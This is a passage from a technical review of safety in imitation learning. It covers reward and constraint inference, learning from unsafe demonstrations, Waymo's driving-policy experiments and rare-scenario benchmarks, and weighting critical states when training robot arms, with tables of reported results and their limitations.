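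A cautious learner's behavior therefore depends on whether it judges its performance relative to the demonstrator's or in absolute terms. In the first case it treats everything the demonstrator didn't do as suspicious, much like occupancy matching, while in the second it can go through the danger. BROIL did better than two older methods on both average return and the tail. One of them, a worst-case method related to Syed and Schapire's, avoided red but wandered so much that it didn't always finish quickly. However, all the scores were computed from the learner's own distribution over rewards, and none were checked against a true reward that the distribution might have missed.

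Brown and colleagues say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety. They also warn against maximum caution, giving the example of a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Inferring the distribution also takes a lot of computation, since it usually means solving the planning problem repeatedly. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the same objective to tasks with continuous movements and unknown dynamics.

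### Constraints inferred from detours

Another approach replaces the penalty with a prohibition. If a learner knows that a demonstrator is trying to get home quickly, and sees the demonstrator take a 20-minute detour around a field, it can infer that something in the field is off limits. The learner then treats the field as forbidden, and doesn't have to decide whether the penalty for crossing it should be 300 or 10 million.

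The inference depends on knowing what the demonstrator would have wanted without the constraints. In *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, Quan, Xu and Liu infer constraints from recorded data and the observed rewards. They report recovering the constraints more accurately than earlier methods. Their method favours explanations that forbid as little as possible, which avoids needless caution but makes it harder to identify hazards that the demonstrator had no reason to approach. If the quickest route to the goal never passed near a cliff, the data contain no detour around it, and the explanation with the fewest prohibitions leaves the cliff unrestricted.

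Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) object in *DexDICE* that many cost functions usually fit the same demonstrations, so the constraint has the same ambiguity as the reward.

A learner can stay close to a demonstrator who obeys the constraints, without inferring the constraints themselves. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, maximise a known task reward while limiting the KL divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the learner's. They can't compute the divergence from learner to demonstrator because they have only samples of the demonstrator's behaviour, so they use the divergence from demonstrator to learner. This hardly penalises rare actions that only the learner takes, and they concede that small divergences may incur high costs.

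### Learning from failures and unsafe trips

If good demonstrations don't include the danger, a designer can collect demonstrations of bad behavior. Accident recordings and user reports of toxic chatbot replies already exist, and catastrophes are not rare in a data set of accidents.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) presents an early method of this kind. The learner moves its feature expectations towards those of successful demonstrations and away from those of failed ones. In simulation and on a real robot, it learned faster and generalised better than a standard method that used only successes, especially when successes were scarce. However, someone must label each demonstration as a success or failure, and according to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), the reward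 must be a linear combination of known features.

A label of "failed" also doesn't record how bad the failure was. A missed turning and a collision with a train both count as one failure, so the learner can tell from the labels which way to change its behavior, but not how much each failure matters. A trip that ends on the closed crossing may differ from a good trip in only one step out of 100. If the failures happened mostly at night, the learner might move further away from driving at night than from driving onto the tracks.

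Labels are expensive, so later work uses a few unsafe trajectories and a large unlabelled pool. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, estimate the occupancy measure of the pool with the unsafe behaviour taken out. In outline, this is a subtraction. If a share η of the pool is unsafe,

ρ_safe = (ρ_pool − η · ρ_unsafe) / (1 − η)

Jang and colleagues report that their learner respected a limit on average cost without earning less reward than other methods. But the subtraction has to be very accurate to remove a rare catastrophe. Suppose 10% of the pool is unsafe, and unsafe drivers spend 0.001 of their steps on closed crossings, so the pool's entry is 0.0001. Subtracting with η = 0.10 correctly gives 0, but η = 0.09 gives 0.000011, slightly more than learner A's entry. Seo and colleagues call this kind of share notoriously hard to identify.

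*UNIQ* (2024) reverses the usual objective and maximises the learner's distance from the unsafe policy. Distance has the same weakness here as in ordinary matching. If a learner drives in a different lane from the unsafe drivers, its policy is already far from theirs, whether or not it stops at crossings.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) point out in *SafeMIL* that it is often feasible to collect whole trajectories of risky behaviour even when nobody can specify the cost of each step. *OSIL* (2026) also starts from a limited set of undesirable trajectories, and assumes that the unlabelled ones all perform the task well but vary in cost. Both methods need examples of the failure they are meant to prevent. Recordings only cover accidents that have already happened, and training a learner to avoid those does not necessarily teach it to avoid a new kind.

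Seo and colleagues collect two sets of good examples instead. One set is safe but possibly slow, and the other is fast but possibly unsafe. The learner matches the fast demonstrator as closely as it can while using only state-action pairs that the safe demonstrator might also have used:

minimise KL(ρ_learner, ρ_fast) subject to ρ_learner(s, a) = 0 wherever ρ_safe(s, a) = 0

This separates where the learner may go from how often it goes there. If a safe driver dawdles in the right lane, the learner doesn't have to copy that. But it may not enter the closed crossing, however little time it would spend there, as if the penalty for entering were unlimited.

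The exact boundary of ρ_safe is unknown, so a classifier learns to tell safe pairs from unlabelled ones. Seo and colleagues set its threshold to reject about 1% of the known safe pairs. They prove that, under several assumptions, an ideal policy within the estimated boundary has a high probability of never entering the unsafe region. The guarantee doesn't cover the policy they train, because that policy gives every action some probability.

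They tested this on 38 simulated tasks with ten trajectories of each kind. Their learner kept its average cost within the limit on 31 tasks, and on 19 of those it had the highest return of any method that stayed within the limit. Another method, which matched the occupancy measures of both demonstrators, stayed within the limit on 32 tasks but had the highest return on only 9, so it was about as safe but usually slower or less successful. Cloning the fast demonstrator kept the average cost within the limit on 5 tasks.

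They also trained a wheeled robot to drive around two obstacles, using ten fast and ten careful runs by a human operator plus 94 unlabelled runs. They ran ten trials of each method.

| Method | Reached the goal | Average time when successful | Steps too close to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the careful runs only | 8 | 36.0 s | 3.8% |
| Matching both sets | 8 | 15.9 s | 0.7% |
| Seo and colleagues' boundary | 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |

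Behavioral cloning on only the careful runs took more than twice as long and still wasn't safe, which is consistent with its tendency to compound errors. Ten trials without a failure are a good start, but at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

The boundary also depends on the safe examples being safe by more than luck. In the simulated tasks, Seo and colleagues labelled a trajectory as safe if its recorded cost was low. A driver who overtook on a blind bend and met nobody would get that label, and the method would then allow overtaking on blind bends. The boundary can also be too strict. With only two safe trajectories, the learner struggled because it couldn't estimate the boundary reliably. A robot that has drifted off course may also reach a state where the boundary allows no action, so the designer still has to choose what the robot does there.

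## Waymo's driving policies: imitation with a reward for avoiding collisions

Nobody can list every kind of hazard on a city street the way a designer can list every kind of square in a gridworld, so a company that trains cars by imitation has to decide which hazards to penalise explicitly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published large tests of imitation with and without such penalties.

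### ChauffeurNet: synthetic mistakes

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a neural network on about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of good driving. When trained only to imitate, the network handled stop signs and ordinary lanes, but on narrow streets the car got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them. Because the recordings contained no collisions, a penalty for colliding would have had little effect once the network had learned to stay near the recorded path.

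Waymo's researchers created examples of driving mistakes by altering recorded paths. They shifted a path's midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the new point. Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road. Extra losses penalised any overlap between the car's predicted position and other objects or off-road areas. The altered examples got a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve. The final version also dropped the imitation loss for a random half of the examples and trained on those using only the other losses.

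In 20 simulated encounters with a parked car, the final version crashed in 10%, while the versions with fewer of these additions crashed about half the time. In another test, where the car started off-centre before a bend, the final version always recovered and pure imitation never did. Although pure imitation drove worse, it predicted the demonstrator's path more accurately than the final version on 10,000 recorded examples.

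### Ranking driving by difficulty

Four years later, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, let the learner make its own mistakes in a simulator. They split more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments, using 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing.

Most of that driving is uneventful. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) examined a random sample of similar data in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. Waymo's car was the only thing moving in about half the segments. In another quarter, other road users were moving but weren't necessarily close enough to matter.

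Bronstein and colleagues built a classifier to find the rest. Waymo's engineers routinely replay recorded segments with an experimental driving program in control. The researchers collected 5,600 segments in which such a program had a collision or near miss and 80,000 in which it didn't, and trained the classifier to tell them apart from the recording alone. They had discarded most of the uneventful segments to balance the data, so only the ranking of the scores is meaningful, and a score of 0.85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of a crash. Near misses and collisions also have the same label, and the researchers suggest including severity in future versions.

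Lu and colleagues applied the classifier to a separate set of 4 million segments and selected the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%. The hardest 1% comprised 40,000 segments for training and 1,200 for testing.

Training only on the hardest 10% of segments gives each of them ten times its natural weight, and training on the hardest 1% gives each a hundred times its natural weight. CVaR weights its tail by the same factor, but its tail is made up of the learner's own worst runs. The classifier instead selects the tail in advance, from situations that were hard for other driving programs.

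### Four learners and a simple reward

Lu and colleagues compared four methods:

- Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions.
- MGAIL, a model-based version of GAIL, matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Its simulator is differentiable, so the program can calculate directly how a change in steering would change the classifier's verdict, which makes training less noisy.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard reinforcement learning method. It trains only on the reward and never tries to copy the recorded actions.
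- BC-SAC combines behaviour cloning with SAC.

The combined method looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ · E_dem[ log π(a | s) ]

The first average is over the learner's own simulated driving, and the second is over the recordings. λ sets the weight on imitation. Both terms guide the policy in states that the recordings cover, but in other states the learner has nothing to copy and relies mainly on the reward R. The program makes eight reinforcement learning updates for each imitation update.

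The reward is the sum of two penalties:

R_collision = min(d_vehicle − 1, 0)

R_off-road = clip(−1 − d_edge, −2, 0)

Here d_vehicle is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and d_edge is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. "Clip" keeps the value between −2 and 0. A car at least a metre from other vehicles and at least a metre inside the road edge gets 0. Touching another vehicle or driving exactly along the edge gives −1 per step. A car a metre or more off the road gets −2.

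These numbers don't measure harm. The penalty per step for a collision at 40 mph is the same as for one at walking pace, and half the penalty for driving a metre onto an empty verge. The reward also has no term for closed level crossings, so a car that crossed the tracks two metres ahead of a train would get no penalty. Lu and colleagues intended the reward to be simple. They use it only for safety and rely on imitation for most of what makes driving good.

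### Failure rates

A segment counts as a failure if the car touches anything or leaves the road. The table shows the percentage of segments that failed after training on the hardest 10%, averaged over three training runs. The last column compares the distance travelled along the route with the demonstrator's.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Progress, all segments |
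|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

On the hardest 1%, BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL and 40% fewer than SAC. In each run of 1,200 test segments, BC-SAC failed about 31 times, compared with about 51 for MGAIL and 52 for SAC. MGAIL's failure rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points across its three runs, so the advantage is probably real, but the 38% figure is imprecise.

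On the full range of driving, the order changed. MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, though the difference was within the variation between runs, and it got further along the route. When both were trained on all the data instead, MGAIL's lead was clearer, with a failure rate of 2.48% against 3.35% for BC-SAC. A developer who looked only at the average over ordinary driving would have chosen MGAIL, the occupancy matcher.

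Lu and colleagues also measured how much each method's failure rate varied across levels of difficulty within the harder half of the data. The standard deviation was 0.37 for BC-SAC, 0.78 for MGAIL and 1.29 for behaviour cloning. A small spread can also come from failing often at every level of difficulty. SAC's failure rate is high throughout and hardly changes between the hardest 50% and the hardest 1%.

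### Harder training data

All four methods did best overall when they trained on the hardest 10%. Each cell below gives the failure rate on the hardest 1% of test segments, then the rate on all segments.

| Method | Trained on everything | Trained on hardest 10% | Trained on hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 9.74 / 4.35 | 5.79 / 3.64 | 7.66 / 6.85 |
| MGAIL | 7.28 / 2.48 | 4.21 / 2.45 | 4.24 / 3.79 |
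| SAC | 5.29 / 6.66 | 4.33 / 5.60 | 4.15 / 5.98 |
| BC-SAC | 3.72 / 3.35 | 2.59 / 2.81 | 3.61 / 3.38 |

Changing the training data reduced MGAIL's failures on hard segments by 42%, slightly more than the 38% gap between it and BC-SAC, and left its failure rate on ordinary driving unchanged. So a large part of MGAIL's weakness came from the driving data it was trained to match, and a designer could fix that part without writing any reward.

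The hardest 1% was too narrow for behaviour cloning, which needs a lot of data to learn good driving. BC-SAC performed better, although its average progress fell to 75% and varied widely between runs.

Bronstein and colleagues had already found similar limits with a learner that combined MGAIL and behaviour cloning. Training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it, with collisions in 1.50% of ordinary test segments compared with 1.46%. Training on the easiest tenth raised collisions to 4.15%, and training on the hardest tenth lowered them to 1.23%. On easy segments, however, the learner trained on the hardest tenth did no better than the one trained on a random tenth, and sometimes did worse. Their preferred schedule weighted all levels of difficulty equally at first, then gradually shifted towards the hard ones. It had a collision rate of 1.25% and the lowest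 overall failure rate.

### Changing the reward

Lu and colleagues tested variants of the reward on a tenth of the hardest 10%. Replacing the distance-based penalties with −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise, led to more failures. This is probably because crashes are rare even in this data, whereas passing another car with half a metre to spare is much more common. A penalty that starts at one metre lets the learner learn from those near misses without having to crash.

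Roughly equal weights on collisions and on leaving the road worked best, as did small safety margins and a balance between imitation and reward. A small bonus for progress got the car noticeably further with little loss of safety, but a large one made it less safe.

### How much this supports the concern about rare events

MGAIL learns by driving in the simulator, so its training includes the consequences of its own errors. Drift should therefore be much less of a problem for it than for behaviour cloning. Yet when trained on all the data, it still failed more than twice as often as usual on hard segments. A loss that gives little weight to brief, harmful contact would explain this. Lu and colleagues also suggest that MGAIL isn't sensitive to small collisions during otherwise realistic driving because it has no explicit penalty for collisions.

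They sorted 40 failures of each method by type:

| Type of failure | MGAIL | BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping something at the side | 16 | 8 |
| Driving into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Leaving the road | 8 | 2 |
| Running a red light and colliding | 2 | 1 |
| Moving into another lane and colliding | 0 | 7 |
| Hit by a car that was replaying its recording | 6 | 15 |

The reward directly penalises clipping and leaving the road, which make up 24 of MGAIL's 40 failures but only 10 of BC-SAC's 40. The reward has no term for lanes, and BC-SAC had seven collisions from straying into another lane, while MGAIL had none. The samples are small, so these counts are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that a reward mostly helps with the hazards it penalises.

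The collisions in the last row arise partly because other road users in the simulator repeat exactly what they did in the recording. If the learner brakes where the demonstrator didn't, the car behind may drive into it. This probably raises BC-SAC's failure rate, because BC-SAC drives more slowly than the demonstrator. It might also explain why BC-SAC and SAC failed more often on ordinary segments than on the harder half. Without these collisions, BC-SAC's failure rate on the hardest 1% would be about 55% below MGAIL's instead of 38%, if the same proportions hold there. But some of these collisions are the learner's own fault, because real cars also get hit from behind when they stop for no reason.

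Difficulty is also only a stand-in for rarity, which Lu and colleagues had no direct way to measure. A busy junction at rush hour is difficult but happens every day. Any driver would fail more often on segments chosen because other programs crashed in them, so MGAIL's decline on hard segments is weak evidence by itself. The comparison with BC-SAC is better evidence, but the two methods differ in their training algorithms as well as in the reward. Training MGAIL with the same collision penalty would have been a cleaner test.

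None of these failures is rare by the standards of real traffic. A failure rate of 2.81% per ten-second segment means one failure about every six minutes. The experiment shows that an explicit penalty reduces common failures in difficult situations, but it provides almost no information about events as rare as learner A's run across the closed crossing.

### Datasets of rare situations

In later work at Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released *WOD-E2E*, a set of 4,021 segments of rarer driving situations for testing programs that go directly from camera images to a planned path. To estimate how rare these situations are, they searched 6.4 million miles of recordings. Automatic rules and a language model picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total. The categories include animals on the road, cyclists losing control, flooded roads,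 construction closures, and rails at intersections.

The usual score for such programs is the average distance error, which measures how far the planned path is from the recorded driver's path on average. Xu and colleagues object that several paths may be equally good, but the recording contains only one. They also doubt scores based on simulated collisions, because these require the position and future movement of every obstacle, which is impractical for a flock of birds, for example. Such scores also penalise leaving the road, even when that is the best way to avoid an accident. The same objection applies to the off-road penalty in BC-SAC.

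Their alternative is the Rater Feedback Score. For each scene, trained raters choose three possible five-second paths and score them from 0 to 10. They deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency, with extra deductions possible when several faults occur together. A program's path then earns

rating × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

where r is its distance from the rated path divided by an allowed distance. At normal speeds, the allowance after five seconds is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthways, and r uses whichever ratio is larger. A path within the allowance gets the full rating, and at twice the allowance a 10 becomes a 1. The program takes the best result over the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

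Across 19 programs, this score and the distance error agreed only loosely. A program with one of the lowest distance errors had a lower rater score than most, and another program had the opposite pattern.

Unlike distance to a recording, the rater score includes human judgement of what is safe. But it hardly reflects how bad a catastrophe is. If a program scores 8 on 999 scenes and drives in front of a train on the last one, its average is 7.996. Without the minimum score of 4, the average would be 7.992, so most of the problem comes from averaging. Rare situations make up a large share of the test, but a rare failure within those situations still barely changes the average.

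*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three strong programs on 151 scenes from this dataset. Annotators compared each planned path with the recorded driver's and judged whether the difference added a threat. An AI system then sorted the threats into 32 types based on California's driver handbook, and people reviewed the results.

| Program | Average distance error | Scenes with an added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
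|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 | 51% | 9% |

The program whose paths were closest to the human driver's added threats most often. When Sun and colleagues looked at one program at a time, distance from the human's path was still somewhat useful for predicting danger, and very large errors were usually dangerous. Distance was much less useful for comparing programs, because it counts a one-metre error towards a cyclist the same as a one-metre error away from one. The rater score was also unreliable, since 40% of the paths in its highest band added a threat.

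These percentages aren't accident rates, because annotators looked for every plausible threat, including poor driving that might cause trouble later. The three annotators who were researchers on the project agreed on 79% of the scenes. The results also aren't enough to establish that closer imitation is generally more dangerous, because they cover only three programs with similar distance errors.

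### Driving developers in 2025 and 2026

Waymo no longer depends mainly on human demonstrations. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its cars have driven far more miles by themselves than the company has recorded from manual driving. Waymo trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation, and a separate critic model flags bad driving in simulation and on the road. Waymo then generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour and trains on those. Another system in the car checks each planned path before the car follows it.

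Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes replayed recordings as insufficient because the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car. The company now uses simulated traffic that does, which addresses one of the main weaknesses in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Waymo also has a model that generates camera and lidar data for situations its cars have never met, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road (Waymo, 2026). NVIDIA is developing similar simulations. Designers can use generated scenes to make rare situations as common in training as they like, but the critic still has to evaluate what the car does in them. Waymo's 2025 account doesn't separate each part's contribution to safety.

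Mobileye, another developer of driving systems, proposes changing the objective itself. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, give the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road. Even if the car always gets it wrong, the case is too rare to add much to the average training loss. They would instead minimise the loss in the worst scenario:

min over policies of max over scenarios s of E[ loss on variations of s ]

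A program called Meteor searches the driving system's failures, proposes a description such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and finds or generates more examples. If the system does much worse on these examples than on average, they are added to the training data. Averaging within each scenario keeps a single mislabelled image from having too much influence.

This objective ignores how often a scenario occurs, so one that occurs once in a billion miles can count as much as one that occurs every day. But the loss still has to reflect harm, because with an ordinary imitation loss, the worst scenario might be one where drivers choose unpredictably between two equally safe lanes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the method and show examples of what it finds, but they don't compare crash rates.

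They also argue, in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), that rare cases need far more data than their rarity suggests. Over T training steps, a case with probability p appears about pT times, and each appearance pushes the network the right way. Common situations with more than one right answer push it about at random, which adds noise of around √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. For the signal to exceed the noise,

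pT > √(T/d), so T > 1/(d · p²)

A case ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many steps. By the same formula, making a case ten times more common in the training data cuts the number of steps by a factor of a hundred, which fits the large benefit that MGAIL got from the hardest 10%. The formula was derived for a small network on an artificial problem, so the exact exponent may not carry over to real driving systems.

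Choosing rare scenarios for training or testing doesn't guarantee that a car will handle them. According to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column on simulation for driverless cars, Waymo recalled about 3,800 taxis in May 2026 because some could drive onto flooded roads. In June it recalled 3,871 because some could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at high speed. Xu and colleagues had listed both hazards the year before. The column doesn't attribute either recall to an imitation loss. It points out that a car may enter a construction zone because it fails to recognise the closure, or because it recognises some of the risks but prioritises the wrong one.

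## Robot arms: weighting states by what a mistake would cost

Waymo's researchers gave hard ten-second driving segments more weight than easy ones. Difficulty also varies within a single demonstration. A robot arm stacking one cube on another spends most of its time moving through empty air, where it can soon correct a small error. An error of the same size just before it grips the cube can ruin the attempt.

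Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, call a state critical if a small error in the action there can make the whole task fail, and they give critical states more weight in training. Being critical is different from being rare or catastrophic. Lining up with a cube is critical, but it happens in every stacking demonstration, and getting it wrong makes only that attempt fail. A car waiting at a closed level crossing with its brake fully on is in a rare state where the worst outcome is a disaster, but the state isn't critical, because braking slightly less leaves the car where it is. Only a large error, such as releasing the brake, would put it on the tracks.

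### Weighting by frequency

A simpler idea is to count unusual behaviour more heavily. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, show why behaviour cloning neglects it. If behaviour i makes up a share ρᵢ of the data, the training loss is

L = Σᵢ ρᵢ · (average loss on behaviour i)

When training stops at an overall loss of L, the loss on behaviour i can still be as high as L/ρᵢ, where ρᵢ is that behaviour's share of the data. For a behaviour that makes up 0.1% of the data, that is 1,000 times the overall loss. If k behaviours are weighted equally, the loss on any one of them is at most k times the new overall loss.

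One test of this used a simulated arm that lifts a block from the left, middle or right of a table. Cutting one position from 21 demonstrations to 9, and giving the other two 27 each, significantly lowered success at that position. Repeating the scarce demonstrations until each position made up an equal share of the training data usually worked as well as collecting balanced data. Repetition did worse when the block was on the right, where a switch often gets in the robot's way and the policy needs varied examples.

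Equal weights also don't account for differences in difficulty. One method, Re-Mix, raises the weight of any behaviour on which the policy does worse than a reference policy trained on the original data. When a third of the demonstrations were poor, Re-Mix raised their share of the weight from 33% to 53% in the lifting task, and success fell. Parekh and colleagues instead estimate the lowest loss achievable on each behaviour and aim to keep the policy's loss above that minimum by the same amount on every behaviour. This cut the poor demonstrations' share to 6%. But they concede that accurate copying isn't the same as success. A robot can drop a ball into a large bin despite errors that would make it miss a moving target.

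Rebalancing may also work less well for larger models. *Beyond the Majority* (2026) reports that ordinary resampling is ineffective for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Facet-0* (2026), a model for precise assembly, was trained with hand-set weights that favour precise steps and recoveries, because moving through free space takes most of the time but does not determine the outcome.

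### How SCRIM scores a state

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, measured a state's criticality as the gap in expected reward between the best action and the average action. They wanted to help people decide when to trust a robot, since a passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still doesn't know which situations it can't handle.

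An average over all actions includes absurd ones, though. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on an empty, straight road. The state looks harmless, but a sudden turn of the wheel could send the car into a wall. A useful measure has to focus on errors the policy might plausibly make.

SCRIM, the method of Ciftci and colleagues, does this by limiting the size of the error:

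1. Train a policy by behaviour cloning and freeze it.
2. Train an adversary by reinforcement learning to add a disturbance δ to each of the policy's actions. No component of δ may exceed a budget ε. With actions scaled from −1 to 1, the budget was 0.005 for stacking cubes and 0.2 for hammering a nail.
3. Give the adversary −1 when the robot succeeds and 0 otherwise, so that it does best by making the robot fail. Alongside it, train a critic, a network Q̄(s, a) that estimates this reward after action a in state s. A higher value means that failure is more likely.
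4. Score each demonstrated state by how much a small error around the demonstrator's action a_dem could raise that value:

C(s) = max over |δ| ≤ ε of Q̄(s, a_dem + δ) − Q̄(s, a_dem)

5. Convert the scores into weights and train a new policy by behaviour cloning.

In step 4, the program uses the disturbance that the adversary picks instead of searching for the exact maximum. Ignoring discounting, a state's score is how much the disturbance lowers the probability of success. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time after the demonstrator's action and 40% after the worst small error, the state scores 0.5. In both cases, the adversary keeps interfering for the rest of the run.

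The size of the budget ε matters because no state is critical when it is tiny and every state is when it is large. Ciftci and colleagues therefore first tried random disturbances of various sizes. On cube stacking, a budget of 0.005 lowered success from 72% to 24%, and 0.02 lowered it to zero.

### From scores to weights

To get weights, the program subtracts the mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives zᵢ for state i. It then computes

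pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

and gives state i the weight N · pᵢ, where N is the number of states. The temperature T controls how strongly the high scores dominate. The program picks T so that the *effective sample size*, 1/Σ pᵢ², is a fixed fraction of N. Equal weights give 100%, and putting all the weight on one state gives 1/N.

Take five states, four with a score of 0 and one with 0.5. The standardised scores are −0.5 and 2. For an effective sample size of 50%, the probabilities have to be 0.1 for each ordinary state and 0.6 for the critical one, since 1/(4 × 0.1² + 0.6²) = 2.5. The weights are therefore 0.5 and 3. Now compare two policies by their squared action errors:

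| Policy | Error in each ordinary state | Error in the critical state | Unweighted average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| Y | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.014 |

Ordinary behaviour cloning prefers X, which is sloppy at the moment that decides the task. With the weights, training prefers Y.

Standardising removes the scale of the scores, so multiplying them all by a million doesn't change the weights. The effective sample size also limits how large a weight can get. If one state in 100,000 is critical, the rest all score 0, and the target effective sample size is 50%, then the critical state gets about 320 times the weight of any other state, however harmful an error there would be. In the level crossing example, the crossing needed a weight of more than 1,000.

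Ciftci and colleagues also prove a bound that supports weighting by criticality. Leaving out small terms, the demonstrator's advantage over the learner is at most

1/((1 − γ)ε²) · E_dem[ C(s) · (action error in s)² ]

The average runs over the states that the demonstrator visits, so each state's criticality is multiplied by how often it is visited. The proof assumes that the expected outcome changes smoothly with the action, which is doubtful for a gripper that either catches a handle or misses it. The bound also suggests weights proportional to C(s), whereas SCRIM's weights grow exponentially with the score. Ciftci and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for the design, not as a guarantee for the trained system.

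### Success rates in simulation

They tested the weights on four simulated tasks, with 20 demonstrations for the hammer task and about 1,000 for each of the others. The table gives the percentage of successes in 100 runs. All the weighted methods converted scores to weights in the same way.

| Weights based on | Stack cubes | Turn faucet | Insert peg | Hammer nail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
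| Nothing (ordinary cloning) | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 | 48.5 |
| Closeness to the object | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Small movements | 41 | 21 | 5 | 69 | 34.0 |
| Spread of values over all actions | 77 | 44.6 | 10 | 65 | 49.2 |
| Best value minus average value | 74 | 33 | 10 | 67 | 46.0 |
| SCRIM | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 | 61.5 |

The gains on stacking and hammering are too large to be chance in the test runs, but the 8-point gain on the faucet could easily be. Ciftci and colleagues also varied the budget and the effective sample size on the stacking and faucet tasks. The figures in the table are the best from those trials, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.005, stacking reached 73% and the faucet 37%, slightly below ordinary cloning.

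Using closeness to the object as a proxy for criticality nearly destroyed the policy's performance. This weighting doesn't distinguish between states after the gripper has reached the object, and it reduces the weight on other states that matter. Badly chosen weights can evidently be much worse than none.

On peg insertion, the original policy was already fairly accurate in the critical states, so extra weight there had little to fix.

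In a more direct test of the scores, the adversary disturbed the original policy either only in the highest-scoring states or in the same number of states picked at random. On the hammer task, disturbing 10% of steps lowered success by 20 points when the states were high-scoring and by 1 point when they were random. On the stacking task, disturbing 5% of steps lowered success by 13 and 6 points, respectively. Random noise of the same size in the high-scoring states lowered success by at most 3 points on any task. The danger therefore comes from errors in particular directions, which a test with random noise would mostly miss.

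The scores can also be used to select data. Ordinary cloning on a quarter of the states, sampled to favour high scores, succeeded 54.0% of the time on average, compared with 48.5% for the full data. A random quarter averaged 47.0%, which means much of the data was redundant. On peg insertion, however, success fell from 26% with the full data to 13% with the quarter that favoured high scores.

### A real arm

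For the hardware tests, Ciftci and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on 70 demonstrations of stacking cubes and 100 of hanging a roll of tape on a hook. They then trained the adversary on the robot, for 50 runs on the first task and 150 on the second. Retraining with the state weights raised success from 56% to 76% on stacking and from 56% to 88% on hanging tape.

Each figure comes from 25 runs. The first gain, from 14 successes to 19, could be luck, but the gain from 14 to 22 is harder to attribute to luck. With a quarter of the data, SCRIM's selection reached 68% and 60%, compared with 52% and 48% for a random quarter.

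Reinforcement learning can also train a correction on top of the frozen policy, without weighting any states. Given the same number of real runs, this reached 60% on stacking and 4% on the tape. Ciftci and colleagues' explanation is that far more actions break a task than improve it, so an adversary learns faster than a corrector. In simulation, the corrector needed more practice than the adversary on most tasks, but less on hammering.

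### Severity

SCRIM gives the adversary a 0 for every failure, whether the arm drops a cube or crushes someone's hand. A designer could instead rate each outcome by how bad it is. Suppose that a small error in one state raises the chance of a failed grasp by 0.5, and in another raises the chance of an injury by 0.001. If an injury is 10,000 times worse than a failed grasp, the states score 0.5 and 10, so the second gets the larger weight.

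The critic would then have to learn a difference of one in a thousand, and the adversary would have to cause injuries, at least in simulation, for the critic to learn from. Small differences are hard to learn. When Ciftci and colleagues added noise much larger than the differences between scores, attacks on the high-scoring states did no more damage than random attacks on three of the four tasks. A half-trained adversary and critic also did no better than random on those three tasks. Practice in simulation is feasible at least for ordinary failures. Scores learned in a simulated copy of the cube-stacking setup raised success in the simulation from 40% to 66%, though nobody has yet tested the resulting policy on the real arm.

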